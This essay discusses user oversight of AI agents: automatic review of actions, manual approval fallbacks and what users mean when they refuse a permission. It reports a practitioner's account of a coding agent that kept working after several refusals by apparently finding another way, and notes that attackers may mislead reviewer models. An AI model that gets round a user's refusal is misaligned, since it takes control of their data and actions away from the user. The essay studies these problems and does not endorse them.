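Wang and colleagues, who reviewed 21 agent products in April 2026, make the best case for keeping the user involved. They argue that some information about what a person wants isn't in the request, so even a perfect model couldn't infer it. For example, if the household's owner has recently separated from a partner, an email giving the partner the family's travel dates may be routine or frightening, and nothing in the message shows which. An attacker who can mislead the agent may also be able to mislead a model that reviews it.

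They also pointed out that none of the 21 products relied on a model alone to check whether an action matched the user's intent. That argument is weaker now that automatic review is the default in a major product. But even there, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code still follows a user's rules to ask before using a tool or to block it. A user can therefore rely on automatic review for ordinary dangers and set a few personal limits, provided they know which limits they need.

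Handing difficult cases back to the user is less reliable. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user then has to make decisions just when something may be wrong, possibly after hours without seeing a prompt. People in Yan's automatic-review group at least knew beforehand that the assistant would ask them about actions it was unsure of.

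Even a refusal may not stop what the user objected to. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that a coding agent had kept working after several refusals, apparently by finding another way to do the task. Someone who refuses to let an assistant open the tax folder may mean "don't use that folder" or "don't use our tax information at all". If the same figures are in an email, only the second would rule out reading them there. A prompt could offer both choices, but the user would have to know that the assistant could find the figures elsewhere to see why the difference mattered.

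Better explanations can help with choices like these, but they demand the most from the user, who has to read each one and apply it to the case at hand. That is much more reasonable to ask when someone connects a new account, perhaps a few times a year, than several hundred times a month. Automatic review still leaves the owner to decide whether to connect the mailbox and the documents folder, because the reviewer only judges what the assistant does with them afterward. The household's owner began by connecting email, but 58.9% of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information.
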